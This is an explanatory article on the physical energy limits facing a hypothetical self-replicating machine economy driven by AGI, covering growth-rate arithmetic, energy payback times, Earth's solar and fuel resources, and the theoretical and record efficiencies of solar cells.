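# Energy limits on large-scale AI and self-replicating machine economies

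## Power, growth rates and machines that build machines

Energy limits on large-scale AI are the physical and engineering constraints on how much computing and manufacturing machines could do, given the energy they can obtain and the heat they must get rid of. An ordinary economy seldom reaches these limits because it runs short of workers long before sunlight. The limits would matter a great deal in an economy where machines did all the work of building more machines, because it could keep reinvesting its output in growth until something other than labour stopped it.

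No self-replicating machine economy exists, but Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that the possibility should be taken seriously. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.) In Binder's account, growth is held back now because nobody can manufacture new workers to operate tools, however cheap the tools become. A firm that doubles its machine tools without finding more machinists gains little. So people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest goes to replacing worn-out equipment. Robots and computer chips would remove this limit, since factories can make them like any other product. The economists Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that automating production so that machines can replicate themselves would raise the growth rate dramatically, even without automated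 research.

Most economists nevertheless expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Binder's series of technical posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, treats that forecast as an unstated prediction that full automation will not happen. That prediction about what machines will be able to do may prove right, and the growth arithmetic below applies only if they can do everything.

### What it means for an economy to copy itself

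A self-replicating machine economy is a set of machines, factories and power plants that together can make more of everything they consist of, without human labour. No single robot has to be able to build another. One factory might make motors and another the wire for the motors, while a mine, a smelter, a chip plant and a solar field supply the rest. The economy has copied itself once it contains two of each. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, think individual robots will probably never replicate themselves. They consider it more likely that an array of factories will make parts for machines that make parts for other machines.

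*Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View* (2018) defines self-replication formally. A function G takes a group of machines and a group of resources and returns the machines they produce. A set of machines M₀ is self-replicating if there is some set of resources R₀ for which G(M₀, R₀) = M₀. No single machine has to reproduce itself, and several robots may need to work at once to produce one. A new machine also can't be among the resources used to make it, which rules out "building" a robot from itself.

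Much then depends on what counts as a resource. *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (2017) recounts an early model by the mathematician John von Neumann, who treated ready-made parts as resources. He imagined a factory in a room full of these parts, with a "universal constructor" that could read instructions and assemble every machine in the factory, including itself. A whole economy also has to make the parts, starting from ore, air and water.

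Engineers call a system's ability to make all of its own parts "closure". *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016), a proposal for industry that starts on the Moon, notes that nearly full closure is vastly easier than full closure, because making electronics and chips requires heavy, specialised equipment. It also warns that this advantage does not last. Suppose, for example, that a 100-tonne factory must import 1% of the mass of each copy. The first copy needs one tonne from outside. After ten doublings, the factories have added more than 100,000 tonnes of machinery and imported over 1,000 tonnes of it, ten times the mass of the original factory.

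Human labour can also be a missing part of this kind. Binder replies that a few tasks that resist automation would delay the process but not prevent it. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before workers ran out. At one doubling a year, that growth would take a little over four years. This argument is weaker if the remaining task takes a decade to learn.

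Even machines that make all their own chips and other parts and do all their own labour have to collect their energy from outside.

### Energy, power, stocks and flows

Power is the rate at which something uses or supplies energy. The joule is the unit of energy, and the watt, equal to one joule per second, is the unit of power. A battery stores a certain number of joules, and a lamp connected to it draws a certain number of watts.

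The human brain is a useful example of converting daily energy use into power. According to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, it needs about 400 kilocalories a day. That is 1.7 million joules over 86,400 seconds, or about 20 watts. Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, gives the same figure for everything the brain does, from perception to thought.

A large AI data centre draws some fifty million times as much. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the biggest site it tracks, Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment in November 2026. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. A thousand megawatts is a gigawatt (GW), which Quartz (2026) equates with the output of a large nuclear power plant.

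Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 trillion watts. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) gets this figure by dividing a year's energy use, 633 exajoules (633 billion billion joules), by the number of seconds in a year. Twenty terawatts would match 20,000 one-gigawatt data centres, or roughly 2,500 watts per person. The comparison with data centres is somewhat loose because the 20 TW counts primary energy, meaning energy as first taken from nature, before losses in power stations and engines, whereas a data centre's gigawatt is electricity. A coal plant has to burn well over two gigawatts' worth of coal to deliver one gigawatt of electricity.

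Energy sources are either stocks or flows. Coal, oil, gas and uranium are stocks, which means their supply is finite and shrinks with use. Deuterium, the heavy hydrogen in seawater that fusion reactors might one day burn, is also a stock. Sunlight is a flow. It arrives at a steady rate whether or not anyone captures it, and nobody can use next year's supply early. A stock limits the total energy an economy can use, while a flow limits how fast the economy can use it.

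### Exponential growth and the time to a limit

A quantity grows exponentially when it adds the same fraction of itself in every equal span of time. If energy use starts at D₀ and grows continuously at rate r per year, then after t years it has reached D₀e^(rt). It doubles every 0.69/r years, 0.69 being the natural logarithm of 2. To find when growth meets a limit L, set D₀e^(rt) equal to L and solve for t:

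t = ln(L/D₀) / r

The time left is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the limit to present use, divided by the growth rate. If the limit is a thousand times present use, the time left is 6.9 divided by the growth rate.

| Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a thousandfold | Time to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 115 years | 345 years | 691 years |
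| 15% | 4.6 years | 15 years | 46 years | 92 years |
| 69% | 1 year | 3.3 years | 10 years | 20 years |

These are continuous rates. A bank that added interest only once a year would have to advertise the 69% case as 100%.

Only the first two of the three rates are based on observed growth. World energy use grew by about 2.1% a year between 1964 and 2024, according to Nachtrieb and Smith, so the top row roughly continues the historical trend. Their 15% is the recent growth rate of data-centre electricity demand. They treat this as AI's growth rate, but the 1.5% of world electricity they assign to AI is the share used by all data centres, most of which did other work when the trend began. The 69% corresponds to Binder's calculation, from US industrial statistics, that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year.

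Multiplying the limit by a thousand, from the fourth column to the fifth, only doubles the time, which at 69% a year adds ten years. In general, a limit m times larger adds ln(m)/r years, whatever the original limit. The Sun gives off about two billion times the light that strikes the Earth, and the natural logarithm of two billion is about 21.5. An economy growing at 15% a year would therefore take about 143 more years to go from using all the Earth's sunlight to using all the Sun's (Nachtrieb and Smith, rounding their logarithms, say 133). At 69%, it would take 31 more years.

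Stocks behave the same way, but the formula is slightly different because it depends on cumulative use. A stock R lasts for ln(1 + rR/D₀)/r years. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans hold enough deuterium for 25 billion years at today's rate of use, which is longer than the Sun will shine. At 15% growth, the same deuterium would last 147 years, if the heat from burning it did not become intolerable well before then.

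These calculations assume that r stays constant, and there are good reasons to doubt that. Nachtrieb and Smith apply a 15% growth rate to all human energy use from the start, yet they project that data centres will match the rest of the world's electricity demand only around 2050. Until then total demand must grow far more slowly, so their dates are too early. They also list factors that could slow AI's growth before physical limits do, including more expensive electricity and more efficient hardware.

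Davidson and Hadshar expect the opposite, that growth will speed up once robots build robots. Practice makes production cheaper, and they guess that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. They had no reliable data on how robot costs fall with experience, so they borrowed the pattern from other industries. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings and the first doubling takes a year, the thousandfold rise takes less than five and a half years, instead of ten at a constant growth rate. Either way, the date at which the limit is reached depends mainly on the growth rate, r. A tenfold error in the limit moves the date by 3.3 years at 69% growth, but halving the growth rate doubles the wait.

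### Why energy payback caps the growth rate

Energy puts one ceiling on r. Embodied energy is all the energy that goes into making a thing, from raw material to installation. The energy payback time T of a power source is how long it must run to produce its own embodied energy. A solar panel that has an embodied energy of 100 megajoules (MJ, millions of joules) and yields 10 MJ a day has a payback time of ten days.

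Suppose a field of 1,000 such panels uses all its energy to make more panels. It produces 10,000 MJ a day, enough for 100 new panels, so it grows by 10% a day, or 1/T. The field doubles in 0.69 × 10, or about seven days, rather than ten, because each new panel starts contributing energy as soon as it is installed. Free labour and unlimited silicon would not speed this up, because the field is already using all its energy. An economy powered by these panels cannot keep growing faster than they do unless it finds ways to do more with each joule.

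Actual growth would be slower than 1/T. If only a share s of the energy goes into new panels, the rate drops to s/T, so a field that uses half its output for computing needs two weeks to double. Panels also wear out. Time passes between spending the energy on a panel and switching it on, and in a fast-growing economy even a short delay slows growth significantly. The other machines may take longer to copy than the panels, in which case the 1/T bound still holds but isn't what limits growth.

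An industry can grow faster than the bound allows for a while by drawing on power stations that it did not build. No Tech Magazine's *Energy cannibalism* (2012) describes this effect, citing a 2009 conference paper by J. M. Pearce. A growing energy industry uses a fraction rT of its output for construction. With a payback time T of two years and growth r of 60% a year, that fraction is 1.2, so the industry takes in more energy than it gives out and existing plants cover the difference. Pearce was concerned with climate policy, since renewable technologies must grow more slowly than 1/T to keep cutting emissions on balance. The same limit applies to a machine economy, but one that had outgrown the old power stations would have no outside supply to cover a deficit.

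The payback time T also depends on how energy is counted. An analyst who counts a panel's embodied energy as primary energy but its output as electricity will get a longer T than one who converts both to the same kind of energy.

### Speed and size

Energy could limit how fast a machine economy grows, how large it becomes, both or neither, because the two limits depend on different quantities. The payback bound on growth rate depends on the energy needed to make a panel and the energy the panel yields. It doesn't depend on the total supply of sunlight, so the maximum rate is the same for an economy with one roof of panels as for one with a desert of them. The maximum size depends on the total flow of energy, or on how much heat a planet can shed, but not on the payback time T.

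A common way to rank civilisations by their energy use is the scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. As quoted in Ćirković (2016), Kardashev defined Type I as a civilisation near the Earth's level at the time, about 4 TW, though later writers often mean one that commands all the energy of its planet. A Type II civilisation harnesses the whole output of its star, and a Type III civilisation that of its galaxy. Kardashev estimated that humanity would reach Type II in 3,200 years if its energy use grew by 1% a year.

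Davidson and Hadshar use different methods to estimate how fast a robot economy could grow and how large it could get. For speed, they compare the value of what factories produce in a year with the value of the factories themselves, and get an initial doubling time of about a year. This estimate doesn't account for energy separately. For size, they divide 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth by the 100 watts on which a human body runs, and get a hundred trillion robots. Manufacturers had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots when Davidson and Hadshar wrote, which leaves room for about thirty doublings. They call their work a rough research note, and 100 watts looks low for a machine that lifts steel all day, even without counting the energy used to smelt the steel. If the true figure were 1,000 watts, the number of robots would fall by 90% and the number of doublings would fall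 from thirty to about twenty-seven.

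## Measurements: energy available on Earth and human use

The number of times a machine economy on Earth could double depends on the ratio of the energy the planet can supply to the energy people use now. Satellites measure the sunlight reaching Earth to within about 0.1%. Human energy use is known less precisely, and two standard statistical reviews give figures for 2025 that differ by 9%.

### What people use now

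The International Energy Agency (IEA) collects energy statistics from governments and grid operators. Its *Global Energy Review 2026* puts total energy supply in 2025 at 655 exajoules (EJ), an average power of 20.8 TW. The total was 634 EJ in 2023 and 646 EJ in 2024. The 633 EJ that Nachtrieb and Smith use is therefore about 3% too low for 2025.

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) gives a lower total than the IEA, 600 EJ, or 19 TW. It counts commercially traded fuels and modern renewable electricity, so it leaves out the firewood and dung that many households gather for cooking. Most of the gap is in renewables, which the IEA puts at 101 EJ and the Energy Institute at about 52 EJ.

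Electricity generation is much smaller, at 32,132 terawatt-hours in 2025 according to the IEA, an average of 3.7 TW. Solar panels produced nearly 2,700 terawatt-hours of this, an average of about 0.3 TW and more than double their 2022 output.

Useful work is a separate measure from both the 20.8 TW and 3.7 TW figures. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* reports that engines and power stations lose roughly two-thirds of the energy in fossil fuels during combustion. In a foreword to the Energy Institute review, the think tank Ember gives the same fraction for the world's whole energy supply, which would leave about 7 TW of useful work. An economy that ran entirely on electricity could therefore do today's work with much less than 20.8 TW. Comparing solar electricity with primary energy thus understates the room for growth, perhaps by a factor of three,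 or about one and a half doublings. The comparisons below still use 20.8 TW because it is better measured.

### From the top of the atmosphere to the ground

Just above the atmosphere, a surface facing the Sun receives 1,361 watts per square metre. The Earth intercepts this light over a disc 6,370 km in radius, for a total of about 174 petawatts (PW), or 174,000 terawatts. This is about 8,400 times human energy use, so human use would match it after about thirteen doublings.

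The Earth's albedo, the fraction of sunlight it reflects, is about 0.3, so clouds, air, ice and bright ground reflect about 52 PW back into space. Water vapour, ozone, dust and clouds absorb roughly another 41 PW, and sea and land absorb the remaining 81 PW.

A solar panel could also catch the light that the surface now reflects, about 13 of the 52 PW that the Earth reflects in total. About 94 PW of sunlight therefore reaches the surface, a little over half of what the Earth intercepts. This figure is uncertain by several per cent, more than the 174 PW figure, because satellites cannot directly measure sunlight arriving at the ground. Climate scientists infer it from ground stations and models. Land covers 29% of the surface and receives about 27 PW.

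In the same budget, sunlight at the top of the atmosphere averages 340 watts per square metre over the whole Earth, day and night. This is a quarter of 1,361 watts because a sphere has four times the area of the disc it presents to the Sun. Reflection and absorption reduce the average to about 185 watts per square metre at the surface.

At noon under a clear tropical sky, the ground receives about 1,000 watts of sunlight per square metre. But the Sun is down for half the day, and when it is low its light spreads over more ground. If the power rises and falls as half a sine wave over twelve hours, the 24-hour average is the peak divided by π, or about 320 watts per square metre. Clouds, winter and the thicker layer of air that low sunlight crosses reduce this to about 200 at a good site. The Atacama Desert in Chile averages close to 300, and Germany about 120.

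### Covering the land

Binder's plan for a fast-growing solar economy starts from the 200-watt site. It assumes panels that convert 25% of sunlight in standard tests and lose a fifth of that output outdoors to dust, heat and wiring:

200 W/m² × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 W/m²

The Earth has 149 million square kilometres of land, or 1.49 × 10¹⁴ square metres. At 40 watts per square metre, this land would deliver 5.96 × 10¹⁵ watts, or about 6 PW. This is nearly 300 times present energy use, or about eight doublings. Energy use would reach 6 PW in 270 years at the historical rate of 2.1% a year, and in 38 years at 15%. An economy that doubled every year would reach it in a little over eight years.

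At 40 watts per square metre, solar panels covering an area the size of Portugal would match all the electricity the world generates today, and panels covering an area slightly larger than Spain would match all primary energy use. Panels on one per cent of the land would supply about 60 TW, three times what people use.

The 6 PW figure is a high estimate because it treats all land, including Antarctica, the Himalayas and every farm, forest and city, as a good solar site, with no gaps between the panels for roads or factories. Its assumed sunlight of 200 watts per square metre is only about 8% too high, since average land receives around 185. The assumption that all the land would be available is more doubtful. Leaving out Antarctica lowers the total by 9%. Covering only a third of the land, about the share that is desert, would lower it to 2 PW, which is about one and a half doublings less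 but still almost a hundred times present use.

Solar output would need about fourteen doublings rather than eight, because it supplies so little of today's energy. Growing from 0.3 TW to 6 PW is a 19,000-fold increase. The Energy Institute reports that solar output grew by about 30% in 2025. If that pace somehow continued, panels would cover the land in under forty years.

### Adding the oceans

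In 2020 Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-run effects of AI, estimated that solar power could supply more than a thousand times the energy civilisation then used. The estimate is over three times Binder's, and it depends on several assumptions:

- Panels cover most of the planet, including the open ocean, where they float on platforms.
- The panels match the best laboratory cells of the time, which converted 39% of ordinary sunlight and 47% of concentrated sunlight. Commercial panels converted a little over 20%.
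- Clouds, air and the angle of the light leave about a quarter of the intercepted sunlight usable.
- Demand grows enough to pay for all this, either because robots and AI multiply the supply of labour or because the human population grows for centuries.

Earth receives 174 PW of sunlight at the top of its atmosphere. Converting a quarter of it at 39% to 47% efficiency would yield 17 to 20 PW, roughly a thousand times the rate of human energy use in 2020.

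The third assumption looks too pessimistic. More than half the intercepted sunlight reaches the surface, and the angle of the light does not reduce the total further, because the area of the Earth's disc already accounts for it. The second assumption is optimistic for mass-produced panels outdoors, and the two errors roughly cancel. Applying Binder's overall 20% to all 94 PW that reaches the surface gives 19 PW, or about 900 times present use. The estimates therefore differ mainly in whether they include the sea, which adds fewer than two doublings.

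It is unclear whether anyone could build solar farms on most of the sea. Developers have floated panels on reservoirs and in sheltered water near islands such as the Maldives. Shulman quotes one analyst who put the extra cost of inland floating systems at 10% to 15% or more. The open ocean has storms, salt and large waves, and power generated there would have to be sent thousands of kilometres or used on the spot. Shulman also notes that dark panels over ice and snow would warm the planet unless something else reflected more light.

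### Wind, rivers, plants, tides and the Earth's heat

Nachtrieb and Smith treat all renewable energy as coming from the Sun. Wind, rivers and plants do run on small shares of the same 174 PW of sunlight, but tides draw on the Earth's rotation and geothermal heat comes from inside the planet. Tidal and geothermal energy are too small to affect Nachtrieb and Smith's conclusion.

| Flow | Approximate ceiling | Multiple of present use | Main limit |
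|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on land and sea | 19,000 TW | 900 | Open ocean |
| Solar panels on all land | 6,000 TW | 290 | Land area |
| Wind near the surface | 400 TW | 19 | Turbines slow the wind |
| Plant growth | 130 TW | 6 | Inefficient photosynthesis, water, nutrients |
| Heat flowing from the Earth's interior | 47 TW | 2 | Slow conduction through rock |
| Rivers | 10 TW | 0.5 | Rainfall and height of land |
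| Tides | 3.7 TW | 0.2 | Pull of the Moon and Sun |

The solar rows allow for conversion losses. The others are mostly totals before such losses, which flatters them.

The upper limit on wind power is the least certain. Each turbine takes momentum from the air, so beyond some density new turbines mainly capture energy that turbines downwind would have used. *Geophysical limits to global wind power* (Marvel, Kravitz and Caldeira, 2013) added drag to a climate model and estimated that turbines near the surface could extract at least 400 TW if they covered the whole planet, including the oceans. For land alone, *Estimating maximum global land surface wind power extractability and associated climatic consequences* (Miller, Gans and Kleidon, 2011) found a limit between 18 and 68 TW. Wind on land might therefore provide about one to three times today's energy supply, but it could not come close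 to providing a hundred times as much.

Rivers carry about 40,000 cubic kilometres of water to the sea each year, and the average height of the land is around 800 metres. If all this water fell that distance through perfect turbines, hydropower could supply at most about 10 TW. The true limit is much lower because much rain falls near sea level and few valleys suit a dam. According to the Energy Institute, hydropower supplied 16 EJ in 2025, an average of 0.5 TW.

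Land plants and ocean algae together fix about 105 billion tonnes of carbon a year beyond what they respire. This new growth stores energy at a rate of about 130 TW, just over a thousandth of the sunlight reaching the surface. Photosynthesis uses only about half of the solar spectrum, and leaves cannot use all the light they receive at midday. Even the most efficient plants convert at most 3% to 6% of the energy in sunlight, and most of the planet is too dry, too cold or too short of nutrients for plants to approach that. A machine economy could in principle burn all of this growth, but doing so would destroy every ecosystem and leave no food.

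Heat flows out of the Earth at about 0.09 watts per square metre, some two thousand times less than the incoming sunlight, and much of it escapes through the sea floor. Geothermal power stations draw on heat that has built up in the rock, and they extract it faster than the flow from below replaces it. Cooling the top ten kilometres of the continents to surface temperature would release about 500 million EJ, but only a fraction of that is recoverable. Most of it lies deeper than ordinary geothermal wells, and power stations convert only a tenth to a fifth of heat at such low temperatures into electricity.

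### Fuels as stocks

Fuels are stocks, so the relevant measure is how long they would last. The table below uses Nachtrieb and Smith's world resource totals for coal, oil, gas, conventional uranium and deuterium. These totals include all the fuel geologists believe exists, even deposits that could not be extracted at a profit today. The rows for seawater uranium and crustal heat are rough calculations from the amount of uranium in the sea and the temperature of the rock.

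The third column shows how long each stock would last at the rate people now use that fuel. The other columns are calculated as if each stock alone had to supply all the energy people use, starting from 655 EJ a year.

| Stock | Size (EJ) | Years at its own present use | Years supplying everything, no growth | Years at 15% growth | Years at 69% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 578,000 | 3,250 | 880 | 33 | 9 |
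| Oil | 33,400 | 173 | 51 | 14 | 5 |
| Natural gas | 27,400 | 185 | 42 | 13 | 5 |
| Uranium, in today's reactors | 5,620 | 181 | 9 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Uranium in seawater, in breeder reactors | 360 million | – | 550,000 | 75 | 19 |
| Heat in the top 10 km of land | 500 million | – | 760,000 | 78 | 19 |
| Deuterium in seawater | 15.8 trillion | – | 24 billion | 147 | 34 |

Nachtrieb and Smith give annual gas use as 48 EJ. This report uses 148 EJ instead, which matches both the volumes in the same table and the IEA's figure.

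Coal looks plentiful here only because the total includes coal that companies could not mine profitably with present methods. The profitable portion is about one trillion tonnes, a twentieth of the total. If coal supplied all the world's energy, that portion would last 44 years in a slow-growing economy, compared with 880 years for the total. In an economy doubling every year, it would last five years, compared with nine.

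The Earth's coal, oil, gas and conventional uranium hold as much energy as the planet intercepts from the Sun in 43 days. They could power the first several doublings of a machine economy, and the mines, wells and power stations already exist, but they could not run a large one. At 6 PW, the output from covering all land with solar panels, the coal would last three years and the oil about two months. Carbon dioxide would be a serious problem long before the fuels ran out.

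The larger stocks need technology that is immature or missing. Today's reactors get less than 1% of the energy in mined uranium, because they mainly split the rare isotope uranium-235. A breeder reactor turns the common isotope, uranium-238, into plutonium and splits that as well. Russia runs two breeders that supply its grid, but nobody has built a large fleet. Breeding would multiply the 5,620 EJ available from conventional uranium by up to 150, making it comparable with coal. An economy that needed more would have to extract uranium from seawater, which contains about three milligrams per tonne. Researchers have done this in trials but never on an industrial scale.

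No fusion power station is operating yet. An American laboratory achieved ignition in 2022, when a fuel pellet released more energy than the lasers had delivered to it, but the lasers drew about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the pellet released.

The deuterium total also assumes a harder kind of fusion than most companies are working on. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate the energy from reactors that burn deuterium alone, and then burn the tritium and helium-3 this produces. Most planned reactors would burn a mix of deuterium and tritium, which ignites at a lower temperature. Tritium is very rare in nature, so operators would have to make it from lithium, which would run out long before deuterium.

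If engineers learned to burn deuterium by itself, it would be the only fuel that could support an economy larger than sunlight allows. The oceans' supply would last about 83 million years at a steady 6 PW. However, burning it would heat the planet in addition to the heat from sunlight.

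## Theory and laboratory tests: how much sunlight can become electricity

Binder estimates that panels on all the Earth's land could supply 6 PW, assuming that they convert 25% of sunlight in standard tests and lose a fifth of that output outdoors. Better cells would supply more from the same land, but land receives only about 27 PW of sunlight. Even perfect conversion, which the laws of physics rule out, would yield only four and a half times Binder's figure, a little over two doublings.

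### How a solar cell works

Sunlight arrives in packets of energy called photons. A photon's energy in electronvolts (eV) is 1,240 divided by its wavelength in nanometres. One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when accelerated through one volt. A blue-green photon at 500 nanometres carries about 2.5 eV, and an infrared one at 1,240 nanometres carries 1 eV.

Electrons in a semiconductor cannot move freely until they gain a minimum energy called the band gap, which is 1.12 eV in silicon. A photon with more energy than this frees an electron and leaves a positively charged vacancy, or hole, while a photon with less passes through without effect. The junction between two differently treated layers lets electrons out on one side of the cell and holes on the other. The electrons do useful work as they travel through an external circuit to rejoin the holes.

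A single photon normally frees only one electron, however much energy it carries. The electron loses any surplus to the crystal as heat within about a trillionth of a second, so a silicon cell gets the same electrical energy from a 2.5 eV photon as from a 1.2 eV photon. The smaller a material's band gap, the more of the photons in sunlight it absorbs, but the less energy it gets from each.

### The Shockley-Queisser limit

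William Shockley and Hans-Joachim Queisser worked out the best possible compromise in *Detailed Balance Limit of Efficiency of p-n Junction Solar Cells* (1961). Earlier estimates of the maximum efficiency relied on measured properties of existing cells, such as how long freed electrons survived. Shockley and Queisser compared this to designing steam engines without knowing the second law of thermodynamics. An engineer could predict the efficiency of a given engine but not how much it could be improved.

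Their calculation starts with an imaginary cell at absolute zero, which gives off no light of its own. They treated the Sun as a perfectly black body at 6,000 kelvin (K, degrees above absolute zero). If every photon above the band gap contributes exactly the energy of the gap, the efficiency is:

u = (band gap × number of photons above the gap) / (total energy of all photons)

This fraction peaks at about 44%, when the gap is 1.1 eV. With that gap, about 22% of the Sun's energy arrives in photons too weak to absorb, and another 34% is excess energy from absorbed photons that turns to heat.

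A real cell is warm, so it must also emit light. Any material that absorbs a given wavelength also emits it, and at equilibrium the two rates are equal, a principle known as detailed balance. Sunlight pushes the cell out of equilibrium by freeing electrons, and some of them fall back into holes and give off photons. In an ideal cell this is the only way to lose a freed electron. The rate of emission rises exponentially with the cell's voltage V:

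emission = (emission in the dark) × e^(V/0.026)

At room temperature, each additional 0.06 volts multiplies emission by ten. The current that leaves the cell is proportional to the photons absorbed minus the photons emitted. At zero volts the current is at its greatest but delivers no power. With the constants in the 1961 paper, a cell with a gap of 1.09 eV emits as many photons as it absorbs at about 0.84 volts, so no current is left to use. That voltage is 77% of the gap. The cell delivers most power slightly below it, where the product of current and voltage is about 87% of what it would be if both could be at their maximum together. Multiplying the three factors gives the efficiency:

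0.44 × 0.77 × 0.87 ≈ 0.29

Without this rounding, Shockley and Queisser's figure is 30%. Of every 100 joules of sunlight, 22 are in photons with too little energy for the cell to absorb, 34 are surplus energy that turns into heat, 14 are lost because re-emission lowers the voltage and current, and 30 become electricity.

The usual modern figure for the Shockley-Queisser limit is 33.7%, at a band gap of 1.34 eV. The calculation uses the measured spectrum of sunlight at ground level instead of a black-body spectrum, and assumes a mirror behind the cell so that the cell emits light only from the front.

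Real cells fall short of the ideal limit because of losses that the model leaves out. PVEducation's *Detailed Balance* lists electrical resistance and the many ways electrons can rejoin holes without giving off light. Shockley and Queisser estimated that in the silicon cells of 1961, only about one electron in ten billion gave off a photon when it rejoined a hole. Manufacturers have since removed most of the defects responsible, but one loss is intrinsic to silicon. In Auger recombination, an electron falling into a hole passes its energy to another electron, which then loses it as heat. This lowers the limit for silicon to about 29.4%.

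A cell could exceed the Shockley-Queisser limit by violating one of the limit's assumptions. Shockley and Queisser noted that a photon with more than about three times the gap energy sometimes frees two electrons, but they left this out because the gain was slight. Researchers have since looked for materials in which this happens more often, though no commercial panel relies on it.

### Stacked cells and concentrated light

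Manufacturers already exceed the single-material limit by stacking cells with different band gaps. The top cell has the largest gap and absorbs the most energetic photons, while less energetic photons pass through to the cells below. A 2.5 eV photon yields at most 1.12 eV in silicon. In a top cell with a 1.7 eV gap, it yields up to 1.7 eV, so the surplus heat falls from 1.38 eV to 0.8 eV.

Two ideal materials with well-chosen gaps could convert about 46% of ordinary sunlight. The most advanced commercial version places a perovskite cell on a silicon one. Perovskites are crystals, usually containing lead and a halogen such as iodine, that manufacturers can deposit as a film less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The Chinese solar manufacturer LONGi (2026) gives the theoretical limit for this pairing as 43%.

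Each additional layer raises a solar cell's maximum efficiency by less than the one before. Wikipedia's *Shockley–Queisser limit* puts the maximum for a cell with infinitely many layers, one for every wavelength, at 68.7% in ordinary sunlight and 86.8% in concentrated sunlight.

Concentrating sunlight raises a solar cell's voltage because the cell then absorbs more light relative to what it emits. A flat cell emits light towards the whole sky, but the Sun fills only about one part in 46,000 of that sky, weighted by the angle at which light strikes the cell. Lenses or mirrors can make sunlight reach the cell from more directions, up to a maximum concentration of about 46,000 times, when it arrives from every direction. Each tenfold increase in concentration adds about 0.06 volts. However, lenses and mirrors can focus only light that comes straight from the Sun, so they have to track it across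 the sky, and they lose the light that clouds and haze scatter.

### Carnot and Landsberg

Thermodynamics limits any device that runs on sunlight, whether or not it uses a semiconductor. Markvart (2022), in *Shockley: Queisser detailed balance limit after 60 years*, rewrites the Shockley-Queisser result in the terms used for heat engine efficiency, expressing each loss as an increase in entropy, a measure of disorder. A converter has to get rid of the entropy it takes in, and it can do so only by giving up some energy as heat.

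Heat Q from a body at temperature Tₛ carries entropy Q/Tₛ. Releasing that entropy into surroundings at temperature Tₐ requires giving up QTₐ/Tₛ of the heat, which leaves a fraction 1 − Tₐ/Tₛ for useful work. This fraction, the Carnot limit, is 95% for a Sun at 6,000 K and an Earth at 300 K. To approach it, a converter would have to be almost as hot as the Sun's surface, and it would then radiate nearly all the energy back and produce almost no power.

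The Landsberg limit, 93.3%, allows for the fact that sunlight is radiation and not heat flowing between two bodies in contact. Radiation carries a third more entropy for the same energy, so the efficiency becomes:

1 − (4/3)(Tₐ/Tₛ) + (1/3)(Tₐ/Tₛ)⁴ = 93.3%

The last term, for radiation that the converter emits, is negligible here. The calculation assumes full concentration and a converter that creates no new entropy. No arrangement of ordinary cells can avoid creating entropy, because light that can travel from the Sun to a cell can also travel back. Physicists have proposed one-way optical devices that would send the emitted light to another converter instead, but nobody has built a power source this way.

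| Limit | Maximum efficiency | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| One material | 33.7% | Ordinary sunlight; freed electrons lost only by emitting light |
| Two materials | About 46% | The same, with the best pair of band gaps |
| Infinitely many materials | 68.7% | Ordinary sunlight |
| Infinitely many materials, full concentration | 86.8% | Only direct sunlight, focused about 46,000 times |
| Landsberg | 93.3% | Full concentration and no new entropy |
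| Carnot | 95% | Reversible heat flow, with almost no power |

### Records in the laboratory

Independent test centres certify solar cells at 25 °C, under light with a standard spectrum and an intensity of 1,000 watts per square metre. *Solar Cell Efficiency Tables (Version 66)* (Green, Dunlop and colleagues, 2025) is part of a series that compiles the results twice a year. The tables normally require a cell of at least one square centimetre, but they include some results from cells as small as 0.05 square centimetres, about the size of a sesame seed.

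Silicon solar cells are close to their efficiency limit. LONGi's best cell reached 28.29% in September 2026 (Bellini, *Longi sets 28.29% world record for single-junction silicon solar cell efficiency*, 2026). That is 3.3 percentage points above the 25.0% the University of New South Wales had reached in 1999, and only about one more point remains before the limit. The best single-material cell in Green and colleagues' tables converts 29.1% of sunlight into electricity. It uses gallium arsenide, an expensive semiconductor with a better band gap than silicon's.

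Perovskite-silicon cells have improved much faster. In July 2026, LONGi announced a cell with a certified efficiency of 35.5%, measured by the European Solar Test Installation, up from 33.9% in November 2023.

Other combinations are further behind. Thipe (2026) reports 27.3% for a stack of three perovskites in *Bilayer approach ramps performance of all-perovskite triple-junction solar cells*. That is less than a single layer of silicon achieves, although the stack's theoretical limit is much higher. DexScience's *Partly ordered molecular layer enables efficient, stable perovskite/CIGS tandem solar cells* (2026) reports a certified 28.94% for perovskite on CIGS, a thin film of copper, indium, gallium and selenium.

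The most efficient solar cells, a type used on satellites, are stacks of semiconductors such as gallium arsenide. Green and colleagues list a five-layer cell from 2013 that converts 38.8% of ordinary sunlight. Under light concentrated 665 times, a four-layer cell from the Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems in Germany reached 47.6% in 2022, a little over half the 86.8% ceiling.

### From a cell to a panel

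Efficiency drops as area grows because current travels further, defects become more likely, and the gaps between cells collect no light. pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) covers Version 68 of the tables, published in mid-2026. The table below combines its figures with the newer records.

| Material | Best cell | Best full-size module | Theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
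| Silicon | 28.3% | 26.4% (1.9 m²) | 29.4% |
| Perovskite | 28.0% (0.05 cm²) | 19.6% (2.81 m²) | About 33% |
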